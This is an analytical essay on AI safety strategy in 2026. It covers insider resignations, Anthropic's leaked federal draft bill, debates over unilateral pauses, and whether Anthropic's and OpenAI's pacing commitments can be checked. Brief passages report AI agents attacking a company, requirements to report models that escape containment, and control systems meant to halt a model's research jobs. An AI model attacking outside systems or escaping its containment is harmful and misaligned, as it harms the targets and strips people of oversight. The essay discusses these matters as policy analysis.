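The US Climate Action Partnership is a close precedent for campaigning alongside companies. General Electric, DuPont, Duke Energy and other large companies formed it with environmental groups in 2007 to ask Congress to cap greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade emission permits. The House of Representatives narrowly passed such a bill in June 2009. BP, ConocoPhillips and Caterpillar left the partnership in February 2010, and the Senate never voted on a bill of its own.

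Theda Skocpol, a political scientist at Harvard, compared the failed climate bill with the health care reform that the same Congress passed. In *Naming the Problem* (2013) she concluded that the environmental groups had relied too much on private bargaining with executives. The groups expected business support to bring Republican votes, but Republican politicians had turned sharply against climate action under pressure from conservative activists and voters. Few ordinary people understood the bill or pressed their senators to pass it, while the health reformers had built a large network of local supporters. A comparison of two bills can't isolate one cause, and the recession also hurt the climate bill.

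The companies in the climate alliance asked for a binding limit on themselves, but Anthropic's 2026 draft federal bill contained no such limit. The environmental groups also didn't depend on those companies for access to what they studied, and few of their members had friends and former colleagues throughout the industry. The AI safety community therefore has a weaker bargaining position than the environmental groups had. It also faces a president who rejects a slowdown. If it relies on the companies' endorsement to get a pacing law through Congress, it will repeat the strategy that Skocpol blames for the climate bill's failure.

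## How criticism and resignations put pressure on companies

Allies of a company can influence it by threatening to leave. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people can respond when an organisation they belong to or buy from gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or object in the hope of changing it, which he called voice. Voice works better when managers believe that people they ignore will leave.

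Suppose losing a research team would cost a company $50 million, and giving the team what it wants would cost $10 million. Managers who care only about money should give in once they think the chance of a walkout is above 20 per cent. If they are sure nobody will leave, they can listen to criticism without acting on it. But once the team has left, the managers gain nothing by giving it what it wanted. The resignations then put pressure on them only through the remaining staff, recruits, and the public.

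Criticism can also weaken when the critics leave. Hirschman noticed that Nigeria's railways stayed bad even though lorries competed with them. The customers who cared most about good service switched to lorries, so the railway lost its loudest critics, and public money covered the lost revenue. An AI company could likewise become less careful if its most worried researchers resigned.

People who never leave also lose influence. Hirschman discussed officials in Lyndon Johnson's government who doubted the Vietnam War but stayed in their jobs. Johnson reportedly greeted one of them, Bill Moyers, as "Mr Stop-the-Bombing". Everyone knew what Moyers would say, which made it easy to ignore. Hirschman noted that such a person can always justify staying, because the worse the policy gets, the more harm they hope to prevent by being there. A safety researcher at a racing company can reason the same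 way and may be right, but this gives managers no reason to fear a resignation.

Researchers who think their AI company's work could kill everyone would still face that danger after leaving. Quitting quietly makes them very little safer, so they have a good reason to explain their decision in public.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, had worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, he at first planned only to resign. When he resigned on 8 September 2026, he also explained why on X.

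In posts that NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'* quotes, he criticised OpenAI and Anthropic for different reasons. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not grasped how much was at stake, and that people at Anthropic had, but believed nobody else would act responsibly and so felt they had to be first. He asked researchers still at the companies to "call for different conditions", and said that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

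Jacob Coxon accused Anthropic of no particular misconduct, and Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up* reports that he told Axios he had not seen the company compromise on safety to beat its rivals. He was worried about what would happen later: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he said in the interview, which appeared in Mills (2026), *Scoop*. He also thought that excessive fear of OpenAI and China was becoming an excuse for going faster. Anthropic couldn't answer his complaint by fixing one bad practice, because he was objecting to the race itself.

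Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, so he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic. He still owned shares in OpenAI and might have profited if Anthropic suffered, though he had criticized OpenAI as well. By 19 November he had pledged to donate his equity, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI #195*.

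Coxon's posts drew more than 100 million views. Hubinger replied publicly that Coxon was right about the danger, and that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". His reply probably made the warning harder to dismiss, because he had a senior job at Anthropic and was staying there.

Four days after the resignation, Amodei published his essay on pacing and promised to admit embedded evaluators. Altman matched the promise the same day. More insiders spoke out over the following weeks. In *AI #189*, in early October, Mowshowitz described a "preference cascade", in which people say what they already believed privately once they see others doing so. He listed another resignation, by David Robinson, and a day of testimony in New York City.

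The order of events doesn't show that Coxon forced Amodei to act. Amodei gave two reasons for his essay, the attack on Hugging Face and the speed at which AI was improving itself, and both predated the resignation. Coxon also cited the attack. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* connects the whole September alarm to such incidents. The same events may therefore have prompted both the resignation and the essay. Anthropic had already paused some of its riskier training in August, and more than a thousand employees of AI companies had signed the letter on pacing in July.

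When Leike and Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, both with public warnings, the big companies did not call for a slowdown. By September 2026, AI agents had attacked a real company, and many more employees were already worried. This suggests that a resignation has more effect when events seem to confirm its warning. Coxon probably made a public reply more urgent. Anthropic's internal drafts could show whether he also prompted the promise on evaluators. He didn't if it was already in a draft from August, but he may have if Amodei added it after 8 September.

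It is no clearer whether pressure caused the training delay. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic's stock-market filing of 26 October already mentioned a delay of more than a month, so the company had decided on it well before Amodei's announcement on 30 November. The decision came after the September alarm, but Anthropic said in the filing that the reason was to better protect the model's weights against theft.

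People who object from inside take risks too. OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, at about the time of the New York testimony. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, says the company dismissed them in simultaneous meetings and gave each a different, weak reason. OpenAI later said there had been a larger breach of trust but didn't say exactly what. The Wall Street Journal's reporting suggested that the firings resulted from a leak investigation. Whether or not OpenAI had good grounds, the firings gave colleagues reason to be more careful about what they said and to whom.

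### The leaked draft bill

The draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to a few congressional offices became public in October 2026. It would have created a legal power to stop a dangerous model, including one a company was using only internally. It would also have stopped states from imposing many rules of their own (preemption).

Under the draft, the Secretary of Commerce would have to personally approve a detailed case and take it to one federal court in Washington. The government would have to show that the danger was imminent, explain how and when the model could cause a catastrophe, and prove that nothing less restrictive would work. The judge would consider the case afresh, without deferring to the government's experts. An order would last 45 days, and the government would have to prove its whole case again to renew it.

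The draft would have barred states from requiring AI companies to publish safety plans and test results, admit independent evaluators or report incidents. By Wiblin's reading, this would have cancelled most of the main AI safety laws in California, Illinois and New York. The draft also listed the power to halt a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, apparently as another power states would lose. But nothing connected that clause to the part that overrode state law, so as written the states would have kept that power.

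Cimino answered the critics for Anthropic within days. Mowshowitz reprints his answer and disputes it point by point.

| Term in the draft | Objection | Anthropic's response |
|---|---|---|
| Only the Commerce Secretary can ask for a stop order | Wiblin: everything depends on one official, so state attorneys general should be able to ask too | Cimino: the power is substantial and needs protection against abuse |
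| The government must prove an imminent danger | Wiblin: a credible 10% chance of extinction within a year might not qualify. Mowshowitz: stop the model first and argue afterwards | Cimino: the bar can't be so high that nobody uses the power; open to discussion |
| States lose their rules on safety plans, evaluators and incident reports | Both: the federal rules are too weak to justify this | Cimino: new wording will leave states a role in setting standards for evaluators and regulating shutdown |
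| A catastrophe means at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage | Mowshowitz: the Hugging Face attack would not count | Cimino: it is "probably time to re-evaluate" the thresholds |

Wiblin grants that Anthropic had reason to limit the federal government's power, since some officials in the Trump administration seemed out to get the company and might use a broad power to extract political favours while ignoring dangerous research. But he argues that if this was the worry, Anthropic should have left more power with the states. He also thinks it is especially dangerous to give control of AI companies to the people who already control the army and the intelligence services.

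Cimino compared the stop order to existing emergency powers over unsafe workplaces and chemicals. Mowshowitz replied that the comparison counts against the draft, because workplace safety law lets the government get a temporary order without warning the employer, even though a bad workplace can't cause a permanent loss of control over the future. He added that the company would choose the evaluator, which might be the government's only source of information from inside the company. His complaint about the thresholds is less convincing, because Cimino said the draft separately required companies to report when a model escapes containment and gets into outside systems.

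Mowshowitz also objected to Anthropic's bargaining. A first draft normally includes more than its author expects to get, so he took this one as a sign that Anthropic would accept even less. Cimino answered that the draft left out some of what Anthropic wanted, and that some members of Congress won't support a bill unless it limits regulation.

Anthropic's position changed after the leak, though Amodei attributed the trouble to communication. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei's essay of 30 November set out five elements as the minimum for a good law and opposed broad preemption. That is much closer to what the critics wanted, but it doesn't settle who could stop a model. When Wiblin wrote, Anthropic had offered states a say over evaluators and off switches but no power to halt training or use, which left "one agency, one court, and only once the threat is imminent".

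The evidence that pressure worked is stronger here than in Coxon's case, because Anthropic answered specific objections and promised to rewrite the clauses critics had objected to. Politics may also have contributed to the change. Mowshowitz expected control of the House of Representatives, and probably the Senate, to change soon, so a compromise designed for the existing Congress was becoming less attractive. Eight states had also asked a court to stop OpenAI from testing advanced models until it had adequate safeguards, so a law that sidelined the states would have faced determined opponents.

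The critics' independence helped them. Wiblin and Mowshowitz could publish their objections immediately without asking Anthropic, and could call the draft unacceptable rather than suggest small corrections. Wiblin also asked Anthropic's staff to tell their employer that the proposal was bad. An evaluator working inside the company would have found that difficult. Even METR accepts redactions and could lose its access.

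But the critics also depended on other people's good relations with the company. Anthropic had shared the draft only with people it expected to work with, and the critics saw it because someone who had a copy leaked it to the press. Wiblin says companies respond to criticism partly because many of their people want to do the right thing, and partly because the companies fear that staff will decide they work for "the bad guys". His own appeal to Anthropic's staff could work only if many of them respected 80,000 Hours.

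### Should companies stop whatever their rivals do?

Wiblin wanted Anthropic to support a better law, while supporters of SURA want the company to stop unilaterally and its employees to quit. Alexander's post *Against SURA* (2026) started a long argument about whether such demands do more harm than good.

He sorts strategies into two groups. Plan A is a global pause, and Plan C is what remains if there isn't one. Plan C resembles the strategy that CA23 attributes to Anthropic, in which a careful company builds a lead and later spends it on alignment. The careful companies then release one safe system just before the others catch up. His argument against SURA runs roughly as follows:

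1. A global pause would be best, and people should work for it, but it probably won't happen.
2. Most of the futures in which humanity survives are therefore ones in which Plan C succeeds.
3. Plan C needs companies at the frontier whose leaders and staff care about alignment.
4. A demand for a unilateral stop affects exactly those companies and people, because the others ignore it.
5. If the demand succeeds and no global deal follows, the least careful companies will build superintelligence with the fewest safety researchers.

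He would rather campaign for a pause while preparing in case it fails. He thinks SURA makes sense only to someone with further beliefs, for example that alignment is almost hopeless under Plan C, that racing is wrong whatever the consequences, or that resignations help bring about a pause.

Mowshowitz accepts more of this than the tone of his reply suggests. He agrees that people should prepare for both plans, which he calls Alexander's strongest point, and that Plan C would suffer if every careful company and researcher stopped and nobody else did. But nobody decides for all of them at once, and one more researcher who quits and explains why may persuade voters and legislators. It may also make the remaining companies more careful, which would help both plans. Mowshowitz thinks most reasonable versions of SURA would have this effect. He denies Alexander's claim that the safety community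 has reached a consensus in favour of SURA.

Mowshowitz and Alexander also disagree about morality. Mowshowitz thinks that building a system that might kill everyone is wrong in itself, and he rejects the excuse that someone else would build it anyway. He was appalled that Alexander compared working on such a system with paying to use one, because a customer adds only a tiny amount to the company's income.

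The largest disagreement is about how hard alignment is. Alexander puts the overall chance of doom at 25 per cent and thinks a really good version of Plan C would work more than 90 per cent of the time. Mowshowitz is very unsure but can see several ways to get a chance of doom above 90 per cent:

- The basic method, which uses a series of ordinary fixes until AI systems can do alignment research themselves, may fail even if people carry it out well.
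- The companies may carry it out badly, which he thinks likely from their current work.
- People may align the AI systems and then use them in a way that still ends in disaster.

Habryka told Alexander that he found it "extremely wild" to expect one group to solve alignment with a lead of 6 to 12 months, which is far longer than the lead CA23 expects Anthropic to have.

Alexander and Mowshowitz also judge the politics differently. The refusals from Washington and Beijing support Alexander's pessimism about a global pause. Mowshowitz sees safety campaigners gaining strength in America, citing a report that Meta withdrew $25 million of the $65 million it had put into the midterm elections to oppose AI regulation. That improves the chances of American AI laws, but it has little bearing on whether China would join a pause.

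An invented example shows how much depends on alignment. Suppose a global pause has a 10 per cent chance of happening, and 95 per cent of futures with a pause turn out well. Suppose also that a SURA campaign would raise the chance of a pause to 15 per cent but make Plan C slightly less likely to work.

| | Chance Plan C works, without and with the campaign | Chance of a good outcome without the campaign | With the campaign |
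|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who thinks alignment is fairly easy | 75%, falling to 70% | 77% | 74% |
| Someone who thinks it is very hard | 10%, falling to 9% | 18.5% | 22% |

The optimist and the pessimist agree about the campaign's effect on politics, but the optimist should oppose it and the pessimist should support it. The optimist should support it only if it would raise the chance of a pause from 10 to more than 28 per cent. But if Mowshowitz is right that moderate versions of the campaign don't weaken Plan C at all, even the optimist should support those.

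In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Geoffrey Irving (2026), a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, complains that Alexander argued against a weak version of the unilateral pause. Irving describes a company that stops its frontier training, moves the researchers to alignment and products, and resumes if its rivals don't follow. Such a company would keep its staff and most of its position. It could also define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with everyone. Alexander prefers that companies promise to pause if others do, but Irving doubts that they would find this easier, because they would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what their rivals were doing, which companies rarely do.

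This is a better proposal than the version Alexander attacks. Its main drawback is the progress a company would lose during the trial, but a company with a lead of several months could give up a few weeks. The proposal also doesn't require safety researchers to quit, and their quitting is the part of SURA that most directly weakens Plan C. Coxon's resignation also did little to weaken Plan C, because he had worked on making models more capable.

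Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that Plan C amounts in practice to open racing, because both start from the idea that "we are the good guys" and should get powerful AI first. He cites an older essay in which Alexander himself praised logical debate because it works better for people who are right, whereas violence works equally well for everyone. Buterin thinks racing is like violence in this respect, because any company or country that trusts its own intentions can use the same argument to justify it. His objection is strong against a company that only claims to be more careful than its rivals and weaker if outsiders can confirm the difference, though they would still have to trust the company with the power it gained.

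### Radical and moderate wings

A demand that a company refuses can still help other campaigners if it makes their requests look modest, or hurt them if it makes the whole movement look unreasonable. Sociologists call both outcomes radical flank effects. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), by Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg, reports two online experiments that tested these effects with 2,772 participants. One was about animal rights and the other about climate change.

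Participants read about a moderate group, whose description never changed, and a second group in the same movement, whose tactics and aims the researchers varied separately. When the second group used radical tactics such as property destruction or violence, participants saw the moderate group as less radical, identified with it more and supported it more. Radical aims alone did not produce this effect.

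A field study of climate protest found something similar. In November 2022, Just Stop Oil activists disrupted the M25, London's orbital motorway, for several days. *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (Ostarek et al., 2024) surveyed the same 1,415 people in Britain before and after the protests. Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. The study had no comparison group that had missed the news, so something else that week could explain part of this small increase.

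Neither study shows that radical tactics help a movement overall. Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found in *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020) that extreme protests reduced support for the movements that used them. Their study participants considered the behaviour immoral and identified less with the protesters.

Most supporters of SURA combine a radical aim with ordinary tactics such as essays, resignations and peaceful protest. Simpson and his colleagues' results therefore give little reason to expect that SURA will make moderate critics more popular, but they don't confirm Alexander's fear of a backlash either.

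In April 2026 somebody threw a petrol bomb at the house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had posted on a public forum run by the campaign group PauseAI. PauseAI condemned the attack without reservation, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Such an attack would be wrong even if it made moderates more popular. It also gives opponents a way to discredit everyone who worries about AI. Mowshowitz says they were already trying to turn the public against anyone connected with AI safety.

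The surveys also measured the opinions of ordinary people, while a company's managers respond to staff, customers, investors and governments. *Social Movements as Extra-institutional Entrepreneurs* (2007), by Brayden King and Sarah Soule, examined how American companies' share prices reacted to protests between 1962 and 1990. Protests lowered a company's share price more when they concerned its workers or customers and when the press covered them widely. They had less effect when the press had already written a lot about the company, probably because investors had other information to judge it by. Anthropic and OpenAI already get a lot of coverage, so a protest by strangers outside their offices is unlikely to worry investors much. Transformer estimated that a march against the AI race in March 2026, which began outside Anthropic's office, drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred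 people. Anthropic's managers would probably worry far more if a few dozen of their own researchers threatened to leave.

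## On what terms a partial partner could be accepted

Researchers have to decide whether to work with an AI company before they can threaten to leave it. Testers, campaigners and donors face the same choice, and they needn't all reach the same answer. Every kind of partnership gives the partner a chance to influence the company and gives the company some help in the race, but the balance between the two is very different for testing a model than for designing one.

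### A rule for each kind of partnership

Let p be the chance that someone's influence changes a company's decision, R the risk that the change removes, and A the risk they add by helping the company compete. They should cooperate if pR > A, so the break-even chance is A / R.

Suppose that helping a company adds 0.2 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, but that changing one of its decisions, such as getting it to keep a dangerous model out of use until its safeguards work, would cut that chance by 2 points. Helping then reduces risk on average only if the chance of changing the decision is above 10 per cent (0.2 / 2). Someone with a 15 per cent chance would remove 0.3 points on average, which is more than they add, while someone with a 5 per cent chance would remove only 0.1 points and should not help.

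These numbers are illustrative, and far too large for one person. But the break-even chance depends only on their ratio, so dividing both by ten thousand leaves it at 10 per cent. People who disagree about how likely catastrophe is can still agree on the rule's answer, provided they agree on how much good a changed decision would do compared with the harm the help would do.

R and A should both measure the difference from what would happen if the person said no, including what a replacement would do. The rule compares cooperating only with staying away, not with other work, so a researcher who could do more good in government should go there even if a job at the company passes. The rule also counts only consequences, so Mowshowitz, who thinks that building a system that might kill everyone is wrong in itself, would have reason to refuse some jobs that pass.

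The table applies the rule to different kinds of partnership, again with illustrative numbers.

| Kind of partnership | Risk removed if a decision changes (points) | Risk added (points) | Break-even chance | Assumed chance | Expected change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a model, with a right to publish | 2 | 0.05 | 2.5% | 5% | Falls by 0.05 |
| Taking a capabilities job | 0.5 | 0.2 | 40% | 2% | Rises by 0.19 |
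| Endorsing the company as a whole | 1 | 0.1 | 10% | 3% | Rises by 0.07 |
| Endorsing one specific measure | 1 | 0.02 | 2% | 5% | Falls by 0.03 |

Testing a company's models is acceptable because it adds little to their abilities and may expose a danger that the company missed, but this depends on the testers' right to publish. If the company could suppress bad findings, the chance that testing would change a decision might drop below 2.5 per cent, and the tests would mainly make the company look responsible. So METR, whose findings Anthropic can't veto, has a better case for its work with Anthropic than SecureBio, which needs permission to publish.

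A capabilities job fails by a wide margin. Even if the next candidate would have done 80 per cent of the same work, taking the job would still add 0.04 points of risk, and the break-even chance would be 8 per cent, four times the assumed chance. A senior engineer might have more influence over how the company trains its models, but would probably also speed the company up more.

General praise gives a company little reason to change, because the company already has it. It may also make the whole race look respectable. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, quotes the AI safety commentator Liron Shapira, who accuses Anthropic of "tractability washing", or making it seem fine for anybody to build AI because a company this worried is building it. Someone who endorses a single measure, such as an inspection rule, can withdraw that support if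 the company drops the measure. Lifland takes roughly this approach, supporting some of Amodei's proposals but rejecting his overall plan.

Buying shares in Anthropic now adds almost nothing to the $81.3 billion it has raised, and gives a donor almost no say in what the company does. The main danger is that owning shares could bias the donor's judgement. Whether to campaign with the company depends on the bill. If the bill would bind Anthropic's next model, the company's support could help change a legislature's decision without giving Anthropic much of an advantage over its rivals.

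### Five tests of a commitment

The chance of changing a decision is the hardest number to estimate, but it should be higher at a company that makes promises outsiders can hold it to. Five tests help to identify such promises.

1. The promise contains a date or a number. Otherwise the company can always claim to be keeping it.
2. Keeping it costs the company something, which makes it a costly signal.
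3. Someone outside the company can check whether it has kept the promise.
4. The company suffers some consequence if it breaks the promise.
5. The company lobbies for laws that match it.

A promise can pass some of these tests and still be worth little. For example, if a company sets a precise deadline but nobody can check whether it was met, partners mostly have to rely on the company's honesty.

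Holden Karnofsky argued for patience with weak promises before he led the rewrite of Anthropic's safety policy. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI Products* (2024), he compares early safety commitments to the rough first version of a product. He argues that rigorous standards might take decades to work out, so companies should try something imperfect and keep improving it. He suggests that critics worry less about missing rigour and ask how often a company revises its framework, and whether it lists its open questions and eventually resolves them.

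This is a good reason not to reject a new promise for failing one or two tests. But a company can also weaken a promise when revising it. One revision removed Anthropic's commitment to define its ASL-4 safeguards in advance. Obsolete found that the main version history didn't explicitly mention the removal, though a marked-up document linked from the page discussed it. Partners should therefore check whether each new version passes more of the tests than the one before.

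### The announcements of 30 November 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI published proposals for limiting AI development on 30 November 2026. Press accounts of Anthropic's announcement focused on three periods: six weeks, 14 days, and 60 to 90 days. All three match what Amodei wrote, but the period of 60 to 90 days is part of a proposal for a law, and Anthropic hasn't promised to follow it.

Anthropic has delayed pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January. Headlines about it halting its next model overstated this. According to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, smaller research projects continue, and Amodei concedes in a footnote that they will make up some of the lost time, though far from all of it. Anthropic hasn't given outsiders a say in whether to extend the delay in January.

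Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models and postponed the full internal deployment of one, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself*. Postponing internal deployment matters more for the speed of the race, because a company's researchers can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

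The 14-day wait is meant to interrupt that process. It starts when Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier. The main exception, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), is that staff may use the model for security and safety research as soon as Anthropic has confirmed that it is safe to use internally. InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026) reports that Anthropic may lengthen the wait and has said it will announce changes.

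The longer wait would apply to every company at or near the frontier if Congress adopted it. In the passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei suggests "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially" for models with "significantly greater capabilities", and would let a qualified agency extend the period substantially. He would allow limited exceptions for safety work. The wait is one of five principles he proposes for a federal law. The others are compulsory risk assessments, government or licensed testing, embedded evaluators, and a power to block models whose safeguards don't match their abilities.

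OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Altman and Greg Brockman, is much less specific. It proposes that there should be limits, which can change over time, on how far superintelligence exceeds human intelligence, and that companies should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. The first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. OpenAI names no threshold, date, enforcing body or penalty. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, in a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

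OpenAI does propose a unit of measurement, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (lower is better). A model with a perplexity of 4 is on average as unsure of the next piece of text as someone choosing between four equally likely options. Eight days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published figures showing the logarithm of perplexity falling from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for later models. He suggested that companies agree not to go below a certain level until monitoring had reached definite milestones.

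InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports two problems with this measure. OpenAI calculated the figures on its own internal code, so outsiders can't verify them, and Pachocki accepts that different companies' figures are hard to compare. Perplexity also misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, so a company could stay within a perplexity limit while its models got much better at research. OpenAI wants to use other evaluations alongside perplexity, and those would have to detect the improvements it misses.

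OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that developers could agree to limit the growth of frontier capabilities to a certain rate per year, but it didn't give the rate. OpenAI's new proposal, three and a half years later, doesn't give one either, which is slow progress even by Karnofsky's patient standard.

### How the announcements do on the tests

The table leaves out the proposed 60-to-90-day wait, since Anthropic hasn't committed itself to it.

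| Commitment | Date or number | Cost | Outside check | Consequence for breach | Matching lobbying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's later start to pretraining | Yes | Probably, but nobody outside knows how much | None announced | Bad publicity, plus legal risk if its stock-market filing was false | Partly |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Yes | Some | None announced | Bad publicity | Partly |
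| OpenAI's limits on superintelligence | No | None yet | No | None | Unclear, because OpenAI leaves government's role open |
| OpenAI's publication of perplexity figures | Yes | Some loss of secrecy | No | None | Doesn't apply |

Anthropic does best on dates and numbers, and worst on checks and consequences. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the run start in January. It argues that the 14-day rule has the same weakness, and that Anthropic decides for itself which work counts as safety research and which as capabilities research. Much work serves both purposes. For example, an engineer who uses a new model to find faults in training code may make the next model both safer and cheaper to train.

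METR could check much of this, because it already has a team inside Anthropic. It would need to see when training ended, which jobs used the new model over the next two weeks and what each job was for. Anthropic could let METR say publicly whether the company kept its promise, without revealing any of the research. Unless it does, the promise depends on trust, and Amodei himself writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

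OpenAI has made more concrete claims elsewhere. In September Altman said OpenAI prepares a "safety case", a written argument that a system is safe enough, before reinforcement learning runs likely to make a frontier model much more capable, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. On 18 November OpenAI described a control system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to end a research job. If the control system fails, frontier research jobs stop too. Outside assessors could read the safety cases and time the shutdown, so either claim would be a better basis for partnership than the statement on superintelligence.

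On lobbying, Anthropic has asked for a law stricter than its own rule, which counts in its favour. But Amodei names no bill or sponsor for the speed limit in his essay, and the draft bill that leaked in October didn't include such a limit. Amodei also says the rules he wants would fall wholly or mainly on frontier companies, but according to David Sacks, the draft covers any model trained with at least 10^25 arithmetic operations, about 1 per cent of what today's leading models need. California and New York set their threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. Sacks adds that the draft also counts later training, so it could cover a start-up that adapts a large free model.

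Sacks was already accusing Anthropic of regulatory capture in 2025, while safety advocates mostly complain that Anthropic's draft bill is too weak. Both complaints can be right, because a bill can cover too many companies and still give the government too little power over the most dangerous ones. Anthropic could answer Sacks by raising the bill's threshold to exempt smaller companies. If it keeps the threshold low after promising to revise the draft, his charge that it wants to burden smaller rivals will be more believable.

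### Reactions from people who want a slowdown

Lifland thinks Amodei's essay is a step in the right direction but doesn't go far enough. The AI Futures Project estimates that a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. These are the middle values of very uncertain forecasts, which generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. The 14-day version would delay office automation by about four weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout.

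By these estimates, the legal wait would be worth having, but it would gain much less time than the extra year or two Amodei hoped for in September. Lifland would make the wait longer, and he still wants an early pause in AI research and development, followed by an international deal.

Lifland also disagrees with Amodei about how to limit speed. UA.News describes two options in the essay. A law could cap the computing power that companies spend on improving AI, or block models that reach a given level of ability without matching safeguards. Amodei prefers the second and Lifland the first. A cap does better on the tests for numbers and verification, because inspectors can count chips and hours more easily than they can judge whether a model's safeguards match its abilities. But a cap would slow a careful company as much as a reckless one. Lifland still thinks government should be able to block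 dangerous models. He expects arguments over individual decisions, since nobody can yet assess the risks reliably, but prefers them to letting companies judge their own work.

Mowshowitz mostly objects to the thinking behind the five principles. He thinks Amodei asserts without argument that careful work will make AI safe, and he doubts that this is true of superintelligence. The two are closer on the law itself. Mowshowitz would accept federal rules that override the states' on everyday matters such as deepfakes and content labels, but not on frontier models.

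Someone who shares Mowshowitz's view can still use the decision rule. They would assign R a low value for changes that only make a company more careful, and a higher value for changes that slow it down. The rule would then favour campaigning for a speed limit over helping to improve a risk report.

### Reactions from people who suspect the motives

Others dismissed both announcements as self-serving. One user commenting on Amodei's post hoped that Google would "crush" the two companies, and another predicted that the two would stop releasing models publicly but continue research internally. InfoQ also quotes a user who compared Anthropic to someone who walks through a gate, locks it and tells everyone else they are free to follow.

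The second user's criticism is right about releases but doesn't account for the pretraining delay and the 14-day rule, both of which apply inside the company.

The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the charge of regulatory capture. In the passage UA.News quotes, he argues that industries capture their regulators over years and mostly in private, whereas people are debating AI rules in public and are already suspicious of the companies. He also argues that business loses power as an issue becomes politically important. His argument applies better to Amodei's public essay than to the draft bill, which Anthropic circulated privately until someone leaked it.

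Reed Albergotti of Semafor argues that a slower race could help the companies make a profit, because each more capable model costs far more than the last. If he is right, a slowdown that every company joined might cost them little or even increase their profits. Their announcements would then be weaker evidence that they are willing to make sacrifices. But the companies would also be more likely to keep an agreement, so safety advocates should welcome a slowdown even if it is profitable.

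### Does Anthropic still fail to act?

Anthropic now does more than call for a slowdown. It has delayed pretraining, moved several senior leaders of its model-building teams to safety work, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. It also now reviews important new training methods for their effect on alignment and monitoring before using them in a model.

Anthropic still counts as a half-loaf company, because it has slowed only slightly. It delayed only one part of its research, and even stopping all of it for six weeks would not have offset the faster pace. If the doubled pace that METR estimated held for a year, the other 46 weeks would produce as much progress as 92 weeks at the old speed. At the bottom of METR's range, they would produce as much as about 60 weeks at the old speed.

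The company's conduct still fits Altman's definition of pacing, which is going more slowly than one otherwise could. A company can meet that definition while speeding up every year, so a partner who wants an actual slowdown should ask for a limit on the rate of progress or on the computing power that produces it.

OpenAI also acts, though mostly after accidents. It describes its September pause as a safety decision taken "at a real competitive cost", while TechCrunch links it to a series of security incidents. The old complaint that companies call for a slowdown but keep racing fits SpaceXAI better, since Musk attached no commitment when he endorsed Amodei's first essay. It also fits Google fairly well. Hassabis supports pacing, but Google kept releasing Gemini 4 models that autumn, and one of its executives, Logan Kilpatrick, said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive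 self-improvement.

### Withdrawing cooperation after a breach

If partners say they will leave when a company breaks its word, they need to settle in advance what counts as a breach. An engineer who used a new Anthropic model on day nine to speed up its successor's training would clearly break the 14-day rule. But Anthropic could also announce that it was shortening the wait to two days, and then the same act would break no rule. Its pledge to pause ended in a similar way, with a new version of the policy. A partner who will leave only over an outright violation may therefore never leave, even if the company keeps weakening its promises. The terms should treat a weakened promise as a breach too, unless the company gives its reasons beforehand and partners have time to object.

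Someone also has to establish whether a breach occurred. Employees may know about one but be afraid to report it, and outside campaigners can't see the records. An embedded evaluator is in the best position to do this, provided the company can't redact the bare fact that it broke a rule. METR and Anthropic could add that condition to their agreement while they are on good terms, since Anthropic would have less reason to agree during a scandal.

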